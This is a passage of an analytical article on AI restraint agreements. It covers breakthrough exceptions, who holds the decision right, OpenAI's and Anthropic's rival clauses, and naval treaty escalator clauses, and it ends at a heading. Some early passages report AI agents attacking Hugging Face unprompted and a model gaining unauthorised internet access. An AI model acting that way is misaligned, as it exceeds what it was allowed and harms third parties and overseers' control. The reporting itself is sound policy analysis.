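# Who decides when a rival's AI breakthrough suspends an agreement to hold back

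## Restraint agreements, breakthrough exceptions and the right to trigger them

A restraint regime is a set of commitments, voluntary or binding, by which AI developers or states limit how fast or how far they develop artificial intelligence. Its parties run the risk that a rival will not hold back while they do. The regime may therefore include a breakthrough exception, a provision that suspends or loosens the restraint because a rival has advanced or is about to. The decision right is the authority to determine whether this condition has been met, and a declaration is the formal act that confirms it and releases one or more parties. Each party might hold the decision right individually, or the parties might give it to a joint commission, a supermajority of the parties or an independent body.

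### Why hold back, and why not alone

The main argument for restraint is that it gives researchers more time to make AI safe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave two reasons for slowing down. He wrote that AI systems had begun to help build their own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and that progress could outrun developers' understanding of what they were making. He also pointed to an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's software agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He feared that a more capable swarm with the same faults could, within 6 to 12 months, take over the internet with a network of hijacked machines. He thought an extra year or two of safety research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce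 the risk. By "pacing" he meant that companies take long enough to make their models safe and that outside evaluators confirm it, not that development halts.

A developer that slows down alone pays the full cost and may buy little safety. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from July, 1,386 employees of the companies that build the most capable systems wrote that every company and every country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai sets out the reasoning behind one proposal for a conditional pause: a laboratory that stops while its competitors go on falls behind technically and commercially, and the wider danger remains. The proposal therefore called for laboratories in several countries, the United States and China among them, to stop together and under verification. OpenAI has some experience of the cost.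 In September 2026 it paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after one of them gained unauthorised internet access, and it said that the pause had set it back against competitors, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*

How much a country risks by holding back is open to dispute. Lennart Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the lead at six to seven months, but argues that a slowdown would shrink it less than most people think. Chinese laboratories learn from American models and reuse techniques already proven in American laboratories. The article estimates that without this help they would be 13 to 14 months behind. If American companies held back new models for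 six months, Chinese companies would lose roughly six months of new material to learn from. Each step up in capability also takes multiplicatively more computing power, so a laboratory that gives up a large share of its computers loses less ground than the share suggests. These estimates are very uncertain, and the article concedes that limits on computing power would still shrink the lead. Each government will decide whether to sign based on its own assessment of the danger, and will not sign if it expects to lose.

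Some states may join an agreement only if they can leave it. Finke argues that states will revise their view of AI's risks and benefits faster than in other fields of policy, and so will prefer an agreement that gives them a plausible way out. A state that is bound too tightly is more likely to cheat. Finke's scenario increases this risk because it assumes that the signatories cannot switch off one another's chips and comply mainly to protect their reputations. But Finke includes the withdrawal clause largely because a state outside the agreement might catch up, and would leave it out if there were no such state. The clause makes signing easier but also makes the agreement less valuable, because every party must plan for another's withdrawal.

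Amodei would address the same fear by slowing the rival. He wants to combine domestic rules with export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, blocks on China's remote access to data centres and better protection against theft of model weights, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). If those measures worked, there would be fewer breakthroughs for anyone to declare, but they do nothing to help an agreement that China itself is supposed to join.

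### What sets the exception apart

Breakthrough exceptions resemble some other ways of loosening an agreement. Finke calls a test a "relaxation condition" if passing it raises the agreed limit on computing power for training a model, and a "termination condition" if passing it ends the agreement. A good test of either kind measures whether the danger that led to the agreement has fallen far enough. A breakthrough exception depends instead on a rival's progress, so it can release a party when AI is no safer than before, or is much more dangerous.

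Withdrawal is broader than a breakthrough exception. It lets a party leave on any grounds the treaty permits, whereas under an exception the agreement may survive with a higher limit or a temporary suspension. A withdrawal clause can still serve the same purpose as an exception. Finke recommends one that lets a state leave after "extraordinary events", with a notice period of four months between announcing its withdrawal and acting on it.

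A remedy for breach applies only when a party has broken the agreement. Russia invoked this kind of ground when it suspended its part in New START, a nuclear arms treaty with the United States, alleging American non-compliance. But a rival's breakthrough may not involve a breach. The rival may never have signed, or it may have signed and kept every rule, in which case an inspector looking only for violations would miss the breakthrough. Finke notes that a cap on computing power leaves room for progress through better data and algorithms, so a party could pull ahead while staying under the cap.

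If the agreement had no breakthrough exception, a state could still invoke general treaty law. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows withdrawal after a fundamental change of circumstances, under strict conditions, and Finke thinks an outside state with a realistic chance of overtaking the signatories would be a likely case. But the parties must not have foreseen the change, which would be hard to claim if they had debated this danger during negotiations.

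### The parts of the decision right

Deciding that a rival has broken through involves several tasks, and different people can do them. Finke describes a case that helps to separate these tasks. A state outside the agreement, until then far behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and starts to build the data centre.

| Part of the decision right | What its holder settles | In the data-centre case |
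|---|---|---|
| Raising the alarm | Whether there is something to look into | An intelligence service reports the building site |
| Finding the facts | What the rival has, and when it will work | Analysts count chips and estimate an opening date |
| Judging whether the facts matter | Whether they satisfy the condition for an exception | Would the site bring its owner level with the signatories? |
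| Authorising the response | Who may now do what | A higher limit for all signatories, or release for one |
| Reviewing the declaration | Whether it still looks right on later evidence | The site turns out to lack electricity |
| Ending the exception | When the restraint returns | The owner joins the agreement or gives up the site |

A self-judging clause lets the party that wants release decide whether the exception applies, and in practice that party tends to control the other parts of the exception too. Anthropic's delay of its next model, announced in November 2026, shows how complete such control can be. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security work is good enough. The post is hostile in tone, but the company's announcement contains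 little to rebut it on this point.

Amodei's plan for "embedded evaluators" would give some of the fact-finding to outside specialists, who would work inside each company with access like an employee's, check whether it keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. They would not authorise anything. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have stopped short of the access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. The essay also raises the question of who decides whether a company's risk assessment is good enough, a matter of judgment that better access would not settle.

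### Two errors, and a threshold between them

A false alarm is a declaration made when no rival advance justifies it, whether the party making it has made an honest mistake or wants an advantage. It ends the restraint needlessly and may start the race the agreement was meant to prevent, because other parties will see that one of them has been released and follow. A missed emergency is a real rival advance that leads to no declaration, or to one that comes too late. It leaves the cautious parties behind a rival that has accepted no limits.

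Making one error rarer makes the other more common, and a little arithmetic shows how. Let *p* be the probability that the rival's advance is real, *F* the harm of a false alarm and *M* the harm of a missed emergency. Declaring carries an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*F*. Not declaring carries an expected harm of *pM*. A declaration is the less harmful choice when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If missing a real emergency would be nine times as bad as a false alarm, a 10% chance that the threat is real is enough to declare an emergency. If a false alarm would be nine times as bad, the decider should wait for 90%. A government that dreads a rival's dominance will set its threshold near 10%, and one that dreads uncontrolled AI will set it near 90%. Two governments could therefore agree on every fact about the data centre and still disagree about whether to declare an emergency, so the threshold depends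 partly on who decides.

The deciding body has to act within the response window, which is the time between a rival's secret advance and the point at which answering it no longer helps. If a country seven months ahead stood still while its rival kept its pace, a six-month inquiry would use up nearly the whole lead. Because time is short, the default outcome, which applies if the body reaches no decision, matters as much as any voting rule. If the restraint continues by default, deadlock will keep it in place even in a real emergency. If it lapses by default, a party that wants release only has to block a decision.

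### Why no instrument can settle it

An agreement with a measured trigger would still need someone to decide whether it had been met, because a score depends on how the tester obtains it. Suppose an agreement sets its trigger at 90% on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, and a rival's model scores 60% under one set-up and 95% under another on the same day. The difference could come from the harness, the software that gives a model its task and manages what information it can see. The lower score might come from a standard harness used for every company's models, and the higher one from a harness that the model's maker designed.

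The agreement would bind the parties under the first set-up and release them under the second, though neither figure would be wrong. The lower figure is better for comparing models on equal terms. But the higher one may be a better guide for a government worried about what a rival can get out of its model with its own tools. The example also assumes that the rival publishes its scores, which a rival with a secret programme would not do.

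A measure closer to the training process has its own problems. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on common limits and stay below them until researchers can understand and monitor AI behaviour better. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text and is lower when the model predicts better. *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026) notes that Pachocki named no first limit and no date. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) raises a technical objection. Models predict text in fragments called tokens, and Anthropic's models split each word into more tokens than OpenAI's do. This makes each token easier to predict, so Anthropic's models would look closer to any fixed limit than they are. Engineers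 could correct for that, and Pachocki left room for "other measurements", but somebody has to choose the correction and decide how much weight to give the other measurements.

Finke finds the same tension in conditions for relaxing an agreement, where conditions that are easier to verify tend to capture the risk less accurately. Finke grades an "extraordinary events" clause low on both ease of verification and accuracy, and high only on preserving sovereignty.

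### AI restraint at the end of 2026

Most existing restraint is voluntary, and much of it is unilateral. When a company's safety policy takes account of rivals, the company itself judges their progress.

The signatories of the July statement asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development because, they wrote, such tools do not yet exist. They did not ask for a pause, and they disagreed about the tools, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reported. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred having a plan to reacting in a panic.

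Amodei's September essay went further. It proposed embedded evaluators first, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. He ranked possible international agreements by difficulty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. A ban on narrow and plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Testing before release would be harder, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still, and a full slowdown or pause the hardest. A breakthrough exception matters most for the last two, where a party that keeps its word could lose ground, though Amodei argued that a speed limit would give up little strategic advantage. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a handful of powerful laboratories in one country would be writing the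 rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, made a related complaint, observing that Amodei's own company was winning the race he wanted to slow.

On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments described in *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that it has no legal force. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a board committee at each company to carry out a review by 31 January 2027. These commitments concern oversight, and none of the reported terms limits how fast a company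 may develop AI.

The United States and China are discussing AI, but not limits on it. In September their leaders agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). When they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). The US Treasury secretary said afterwards that both had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump opposed global regulation of AI at the same summit (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). A declaration that the United States and nine partner countries signed that month concerns the security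 of AI supply chains, not restraint (News, *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains*, 2026).

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a US law that would include speed limits on self-improvement. He still rejected a pause because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to make every developer wait 60 to 90 days. His outline would also let the government block models it considers unsafe, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a rival bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI. Democrats will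 control both houses of Congress from January, but it is unclear what they will do about AI, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

No agreement reported between October and early December 2026 appears to contain a breakthrough exception or to name anyone who would decide when it applies. The companies hardly need one for now, because a company that has made no enforceable promise already controls every part of the decision and can end its restraint without declaring anything.

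## AI companies that judge their rivals' progress themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written down how a rival's conduct may change the precautions they take. Both use self-judging clauses, which let the company itself decide whether the conditions are met. OpenAI's safeguards stay in force unless the company declares that a rival has changed the situation. Anthropic's strictest precautions bind it only if it is satisfied that its rivals are taking them too, or that it is far enough ahead to take them even if rivals don't. So when nobody knows what rivals are doing, OpenAI keeps its safeguards by default, while Anthropic is free to carry on without its strictest precautions.

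### OpenAI's four conditions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company handles models that could cause severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research, with two thresholds in each area. A model with "High" capability makes known routes to severe harm significantly easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability opens up an unprecedented route to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have safeguards in place while developing it.

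The clause on rivals appears under the heading "marginal risk", which here means the risk that a company's own model adds to the risk others have already created. If another leading developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in that area. It must meet four conditions:

1. It has rigorously confirmed that the rival has done this.
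2. It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It publicly acknowledges the change.
4. It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

These conditions make the clause narrower than a general breakthrough exception. A rival that overtook OpenAI but had good safeguards would not trigger it. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The text allows that, but OpenAI would still have to protect its model better than the rival had.

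Confirming that a rival had triggered the clause would be difficult. The clause covers systems that a rival has developed as well as those it has released, although OpenAI's summary, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), mentions only release. Outsiders can test a released model, but they cannot test one that a competitor keeps to itself or see many of the safeguards around it. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI cited its autumn training pause as a safety choice it had to make without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. A company in that position could rigorously confirm a rival's carelessness only in fairly obvious cases, such as a dangerous model that anyone can download and run.

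The second condition also leaves room for error, because each company would assess only its own contribution and the framework makes nobody responsible for adding them up. Suppose a careless developer has pushed the yearly chance of a catastrophe to 10%. Five other companies have clauses like OpenAI's, and each calculates that weakening its safeguards would add one percentage point. Each might reasonably call one point too small to matter, but if all five go ahead, the risk rises to 15%.

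A rival's release can also influence OpenAI without any declaration. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders, assesses whether the safeguards for each planned release are sufficient. Among other things, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. The four conditions apply when OpenAI adjusts the level of safeguards it requires. If the panel finds ordinary safeguards sufficient partly because similar models are already available, it is unclear whether OpenAI has made such an adjustment, and it may not have to announce one. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, with redactions, so the argument might still become public.

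### The chief executive decides

The framework gives final decisions to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone they designate. The Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, chooses its chair, and can decide without it. The framework states that the group cannot "filibuster". This prevents deadlock, which is useful when there is little time to respond, but it also lets a chief executive respond to a rival's release without anyone's prior consent.

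The board acts mostly after a decision has been made. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse them. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. That gives the committee some distance from management, but the reports it can demand come from management. A late reversal would also achieve less than an early refusal, because OpenAI can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but cannot undo harm already done or make competitors reverse their own responses.

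The leadership also controls the wording of the clause. As with other decisions, the advisory group makes a recommendation on changes to the framework, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision.

In August 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to "evolve" its framework to bring together safeguards for training and release. The announcement did not mention the rival clause. OpenAI does not appear to have published a revised framework by early December, so the April 2025 clause seems to remain in force. OpenAI has since described stricter practices. Models must pass a safety review before each new stage, and the company now uses safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to proceed.

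### How Anthropic's clause grew looser

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its counterpart to OpenAI's framework, has dealt with rivals since its first version in September 2023. That version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic would then have consulted governments and made its case in public as far as possible.

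The second version, of October 2024, relaxed the conditions for lowering safeguards. Anthropic could now lower its own if another developer had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. The justification was that Anthropic would then add little to the danger. If it lowered its safeguards, it promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act.

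Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which had reached version 3.4 by July, explains that the earlier policy had committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, divided the company's precautions into two sets. Anthropic expects to carry out the first set regardless of its competitors. It recommends the second, stricter set to the whole industry but will not promise to follow it alone.

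In an appendix on competitors, Anthropic commits to following the industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A rival's advance can therefore end Anthropic's duty to pause even if Anthropic hasn't shown that the rival is dangerous.

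Under its policy, Anthropic treats the threshold for automated research as crossed if its models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase. Its own plan for that point includes ambitious security research, complete records of its AI development, tests of its models' behaviour, and a published risk report that at least one outside expert has reviewed.

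The industry-wide recommendation is much more demanding. A developer should make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal its models to make a catastrophe significantly more likely. It should make a similar argument about malicious insiders, with controls that apply even to the chief executive. Anthropic is free to fall short of this standard if it doubts that its rivals are meeting the standard themselves.

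That choice may come soon. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. That is close to the doubling the policy uses as its test, though METR may not have measured quite the same thing.

Anthropic has also found it hard to tell when a model crosses a threshold, and its explanation of the rewrite gives biological risk as an example (Anthropic, 2026). Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not establish that the risk was high. It supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic adopted the stricter safeguards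 anyway, as a precaution. If a developer cannot settle the matter with full access to a model, it will know even less about a rival's model.

Anthropic's policy can oblige it to hold back when it has a significant lead. The company therefore has a reason to play down its lead when it applies the policy, although it has a commercial reason to advertise that lead everywhere else. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq stock exchange in November 2026, so it now has to persuade investors as well as customers. Outsiders could compare what it tells both groups with what it claims under the policy.

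### What the trust can do

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is an independent body that appoints part of Anthropic's board. Since version 3.2 of the policy (April 2026), the Trust has been able to request an external review of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. Anthropic must also brief the Trust regularly, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026).

These powers could matter when Anthropic cites its rivals to justify a decision. In its reports, the company must explain whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks, and address any gap between its precautions and those it recommends to the industry. A reviewer would see the report with few or no redactions and publish an assessment of the reasoning. The trust could expose a weak argument this way, but none of the three powers lets it stop a model. The regular reports also appear only every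 three to six months, so the trust's influence over the board may matter more in an urgent case.

Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between late February and early July 2026. Version 3.1 made clear that the company may pause development whenever it thinks fit, even if the policy does not require it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company is planning a separate policy framework on the pace of AI development.

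### Helping a rival instead of racing it

OpenAI's 2018 Charter prescribes the opposite response to a rival's breakthrough. If another project that shares its values and takes safety seriously comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with that project and start helping it. The Charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggests a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger.

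The reasoning behind the clause is that a late-stage race would leave too little time for precautions, so the company that is behind should stop competing. A company gains no freedom under the clause by declaring a rival near AGI, which removes the usual motive for a false alarm. The danger is that OpenAI would not make the declaration at all. It would have to conclude both that it was losing and that the winner deserved its help, and it could avoid the obligation by doubting the rival's values. The clause also doesn't help against a reckless rival, the case that both companies' later policies address.

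| | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Anthropic's policy, version 3 | OpenAI's Charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A rival builds or releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Rivals take the same precautions, or Anthropic has a significant lead | A safety-conscious project is close to AGI |
| Effect | OpenAI may lower its safeguards | Stricter restraint applies | OpenAI stops competing and helps |
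| Evidence | Rigorous confirmation | Anthropic's confidence about its rivals | Typically, better-than-even odds within two years |
| Decider | Chief executive or delegate; the board can reverse | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Publication | OpenAI must acknowledge the change | Regular risk reports | No duty |
| Outside check | At OpenAI's discretion | External review of some reports, which the trust can request | None |

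Two other companies have adopted looser versions of the same idea. Google DeepMind stated in the February 2025 edition of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published the same month, a model reached the highest level of risk only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a rival's model already made the same scenario possible, Meta's model might no longer meet that definition, and the company would not have to declare anything.

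### No known use, and several pauses

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have invoked its clause in public. OpenAI would have to acknowledge doing so, and its 2026 announcements describe stronger safeguards. In September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, which required stronger safeguards. Anthropic wrote in July that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer stops while others continue with weak protections, had not yet arisen.

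A company can rewrite its voluntary policy instead of declaring that a rival has crossed a threshold, as Anthropic did in February, so the absence of declarations is weak evidence of how well the clauses restrain anyone. The second version of Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its safeguards only after finding that a particular rival had crossed a threshold or was about to. Replacing the policy required no such finding and freed Anthropic from more than the clause would have. Anthropic gave its reasons openly, including the ambiguous thresholds, a political climate hostile to regulation, and security standards that no company could reach alone. But it loosened its commitment because it expected a problem with rivals that had not yet occurred.

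Both companies nevertheless held back during 2026 while their competitors continued. OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks in the summer and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Its September pause, after one of its models reached the internet, lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Anthropic's six-week delay did not follow an incident, and the company promised to extend the delay if its security was not good enough by January. It used the time to move staff to security work, and found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. It also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

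These episodes weaken the claim that competition makes it impossible to hold back alone. But they were short, and no one has yet tested a pause long enough to use up a typical lead.

### Whether the interested party should judge

Anthropic's main defence is that pausing alone can make the world less safe, because developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the others. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, and Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the policy, have defended the rewrite in similar terms.

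The argument depends on how much good a careful company does by staying in front. Amodei believes it does a great deal. He describes a "race to the top" in which rivals copy good practices because recruits and customers value them. For example, he asks candidates who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. He accepts that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, and that a company can have some of this influence without being ahead. thezvi draws the opposite conclusion from those admissions, saying that Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence leads others to pursue it too, and that if a company in second place can still set an example, it loses less by slowing down than Amodei's argument implies.

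Critics also object that the company deciding on a release is the one that gains from it. A company under commercial pressure will be tempted to see its rivals as careless or close behind, and its clause lets it act on that belief. The next company can then cite those relaxed safeguards to justify relaxing its own. OpenAI's fourth condition slows this process by requiring each company to keep stronger safeguards than the rival it cites. But the least careful developer still sets the minimum standard, and if it cuts its safeguards further, everyone else may follow, which is the outcome that defenders of the clauses wanted to avoid.

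Publicity provides some protection, because a company that declared a rival's safeguards inadequate would face a reply from the rival and scrutiny from journalists and its own staff. Outside evaluators could help too, but OpenAI's new programme gives them only limited access. Only two of the four organisations involved seem to be allowed to speak to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages, according to a researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says it expects to deepen the arrangement over time, but even full access to OpenAI would not show evaluators what the rival had done, which would be the basis for the declaration.

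Anthropic's decision to withdraw its old promise can also be defended as honest. The company could have kept the promise in name by defining the higher levels of safeguards so that they were easy to meet. It argued that this would have betrayed the purpose of the policy, and that it was better to commit only to what it could do alone. A modest promise that a company keeps is worth more than an ambitious one that it weakens without saying so. But the old promise was valuable because it was supposed to hold when it became hard to keep, and Anthropic withdrew it as that point approached.

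Neither company presents relying on its own judgment as ideal. Anthropic's policy states that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It says the best solution would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether their arguments are adequate. In November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed common standards that would require companies to prove their safeguards were sufficient each time a model was about to pass a set level of capability. InfoCom notes that they left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments might play.

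Until such a system exists, the companies also decide when to stop altogether. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He did not say what evidence would persuade it, or who at the company would decide.

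## Treaties that let each state judge for itself

Unlike a company with its own safety policy, a state cannot rewrite a treaty alone, so it has to use whatever means of release the treaty or general law provides. Self-judging clauses in treaties take three main forms. An escalator clause raises a limit while the treaty stays in force, a withdrawal clause lets a state leave, and a security exception excuses a particular measure that would otherwise break the rules. All three give the state that wants release a large say, but they differ in how long it must wait and in what other states can dispute.

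### The naval escalator clauses

In the Washington Treaty of 1922, the main naval powers agreed to limit their fleets. According to the text held by the National Library of New Zealand, a power that thought a change of circumstances had materially affected its naval security could only call a conference, where any amendment needed mutual agreement.

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 went much further in letting each state judge for itself. Part III limited the cruisers, destroyers and submarines of the United States, Britain and Japan, while France and Italy stayed out of that part. Under Article 21, which the New Zealand archive Papers Past reproduces, a party could enlarge its own fleet if new construction by an outsider materially affected its security "in the opinion of that Party". It had to tell the other two how much it would add and why, but it did not have to wait or persuade them.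 They could then make a proportionate increase in the same category of ship, and the parties would consult only after that.

The other parties had the right to a proportionate increase, so no party could use the clause to gain much on them. But the wording was ambiguous, and American officials disagreed over whether the United States could add heavy cruisers if another party had added light ones. The U.S. State Department's *Retention of naval tonnage* records that in 1936 all three parties kept tonnage under Article 21 and a related article.

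Japan and Italy did not sign the next treaty, in March 1936. Norman Davis, who had led the American delegation, called their absence regrettable but unavoidable (*Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis*, 1936). The remaining parties, chiefly the United States, Britain and France, limited battleships to 35,000 tons and wrote several exceptions into the treaty (NavWeaps, *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*).

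| Article | Trigger | Who judges | Wait | What it releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A party to the 1922 treaty fails to accept the 14-inch limit on guns by April 1937 | Nobody; the deadline settles it | None | 16-inch guns for everyone |
| 6 | Any power's cruiser building affects a party's security | That party | The usual four months' notice of a new ship | Larger cruisers, for all parties |
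| 24 | A party is at war and its defence needs change | That party | None | Whatever obligations it names; others may follow if talks fail |
| 25 | An outsider authorises, builds or acquires a ship above the limits | Each party judges its own need; the text names no judge of the fact | Three months | Limits on ship size and guns until the end of 1942 |
| 26 | Any other change affects a party's security | That party | Three months | Building plans for the current year |

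Articles 25 and 26 gave a party less discretion when the release was larger. A party could change one year's building plans on its own opinion alone, but to escape the limits on size and guns for the rest of the treaty, it needed a fact about the ships of a country outside the treaty. Article 26 also barred a party from citing construction that another party had carried out within the limits. A similar rule in an AI agreement would stop a state from claiming release because another signatory had pulled ahead without breaking any rule.

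Under Article 25, a party that meant to depart from the limits first had to state exactly how far and why. All the parties then had to try to keep the departures small. Three months (counted as 90 days) after the first notification, every party became free to depart unless they had agreed otherwise, so one state's declaration could release all the others.

### Japan's silence in 1938

By early 1938 the American, British and French governments had heard reports that Japan was building battleships above the limit. According to ibiblio's *Events Leading Up to World War II*, Japan refused on 12 February to reveal its plans to the United States, complaining that no fair disarmament treaty existed.

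After the refusal, Washington could not establish the fact that Article 25 required. Moffat's *Memorandum by the Chief of the Division of European Affairs* describes the argument that followed. The US Navy wanted to act alone under Article 25 and free itself from the limits on every type of ship. Davis wanted to act with Britain and lift the limits only for ships that the United States intended to build. He preferred Article 26 because he thought the government could not certify that Japan had authorised or built the ships.

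Cordell Hull, the secretary of state, had the same doubt. In *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom*, a telegram of 8 March that President Roosevelt approved, Hull (1938) wrote that there was "no completely convincing evidence" that Japan had violated the limits, although its refusal to provide information did affect American security. Later that month, in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom*, Hull still thought Article 26 legally safer but agreed to use Article 25. He proposed to argue that Japan's refusal left the parties no choice but to accept the reports. Britain used much the same reasoning in its formal note, quoted in Papers Past's *NAVY STRENGTH*.

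The governments had treated Japan's silence as proof that it was building ships above the limit. That was a weak inference, because a state with nothing unusual to hide may also refuse to describe its military plans. It happened to be correct, since Japan had laid down the battleship *Yamato* in November 1937, and at about 64,000 tons she was far above the limit. But the clause would have released the parties even if the reports had been false, because nobody had the authority to reject their reading of the evidence.

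The United States gave formal notice at the start of April. France said it would keep to 35,000 tons unless another European power exceeded that limit, according to Papers Past's *NAVAL FORCE*. The consultations ended with a protocol that the three governments signed on June 30, 1938 (U.S. State Department, *Protocol signed June 30, 1938*). Hull had insisted in March that the United States did not intend to accept any upper limit on the size of its battleships, but the parties settled on 45,000 tons, according to the encyclopaedia article *Second London Naval Treaty*. Without that agreement, they would have had no limit on battleships under Article 25.

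The year before, British officials had feared that using the escalator clause would "bring the whole Treaty system to the ground", according to correspondence published by the U.S. State Department. But the treaty survived with a higher limit until war broke out in September 1939. The 90-day wait did the parties little harm because a battleship took years to build. *Yamato* did not enter service until December 1941, and the United States laid down its first 45,000-ton battleships only in 1940. An AI developer released from a limit on training could use that freedom much sooner, and so could its rival.

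### Leaving for "supreme interests"

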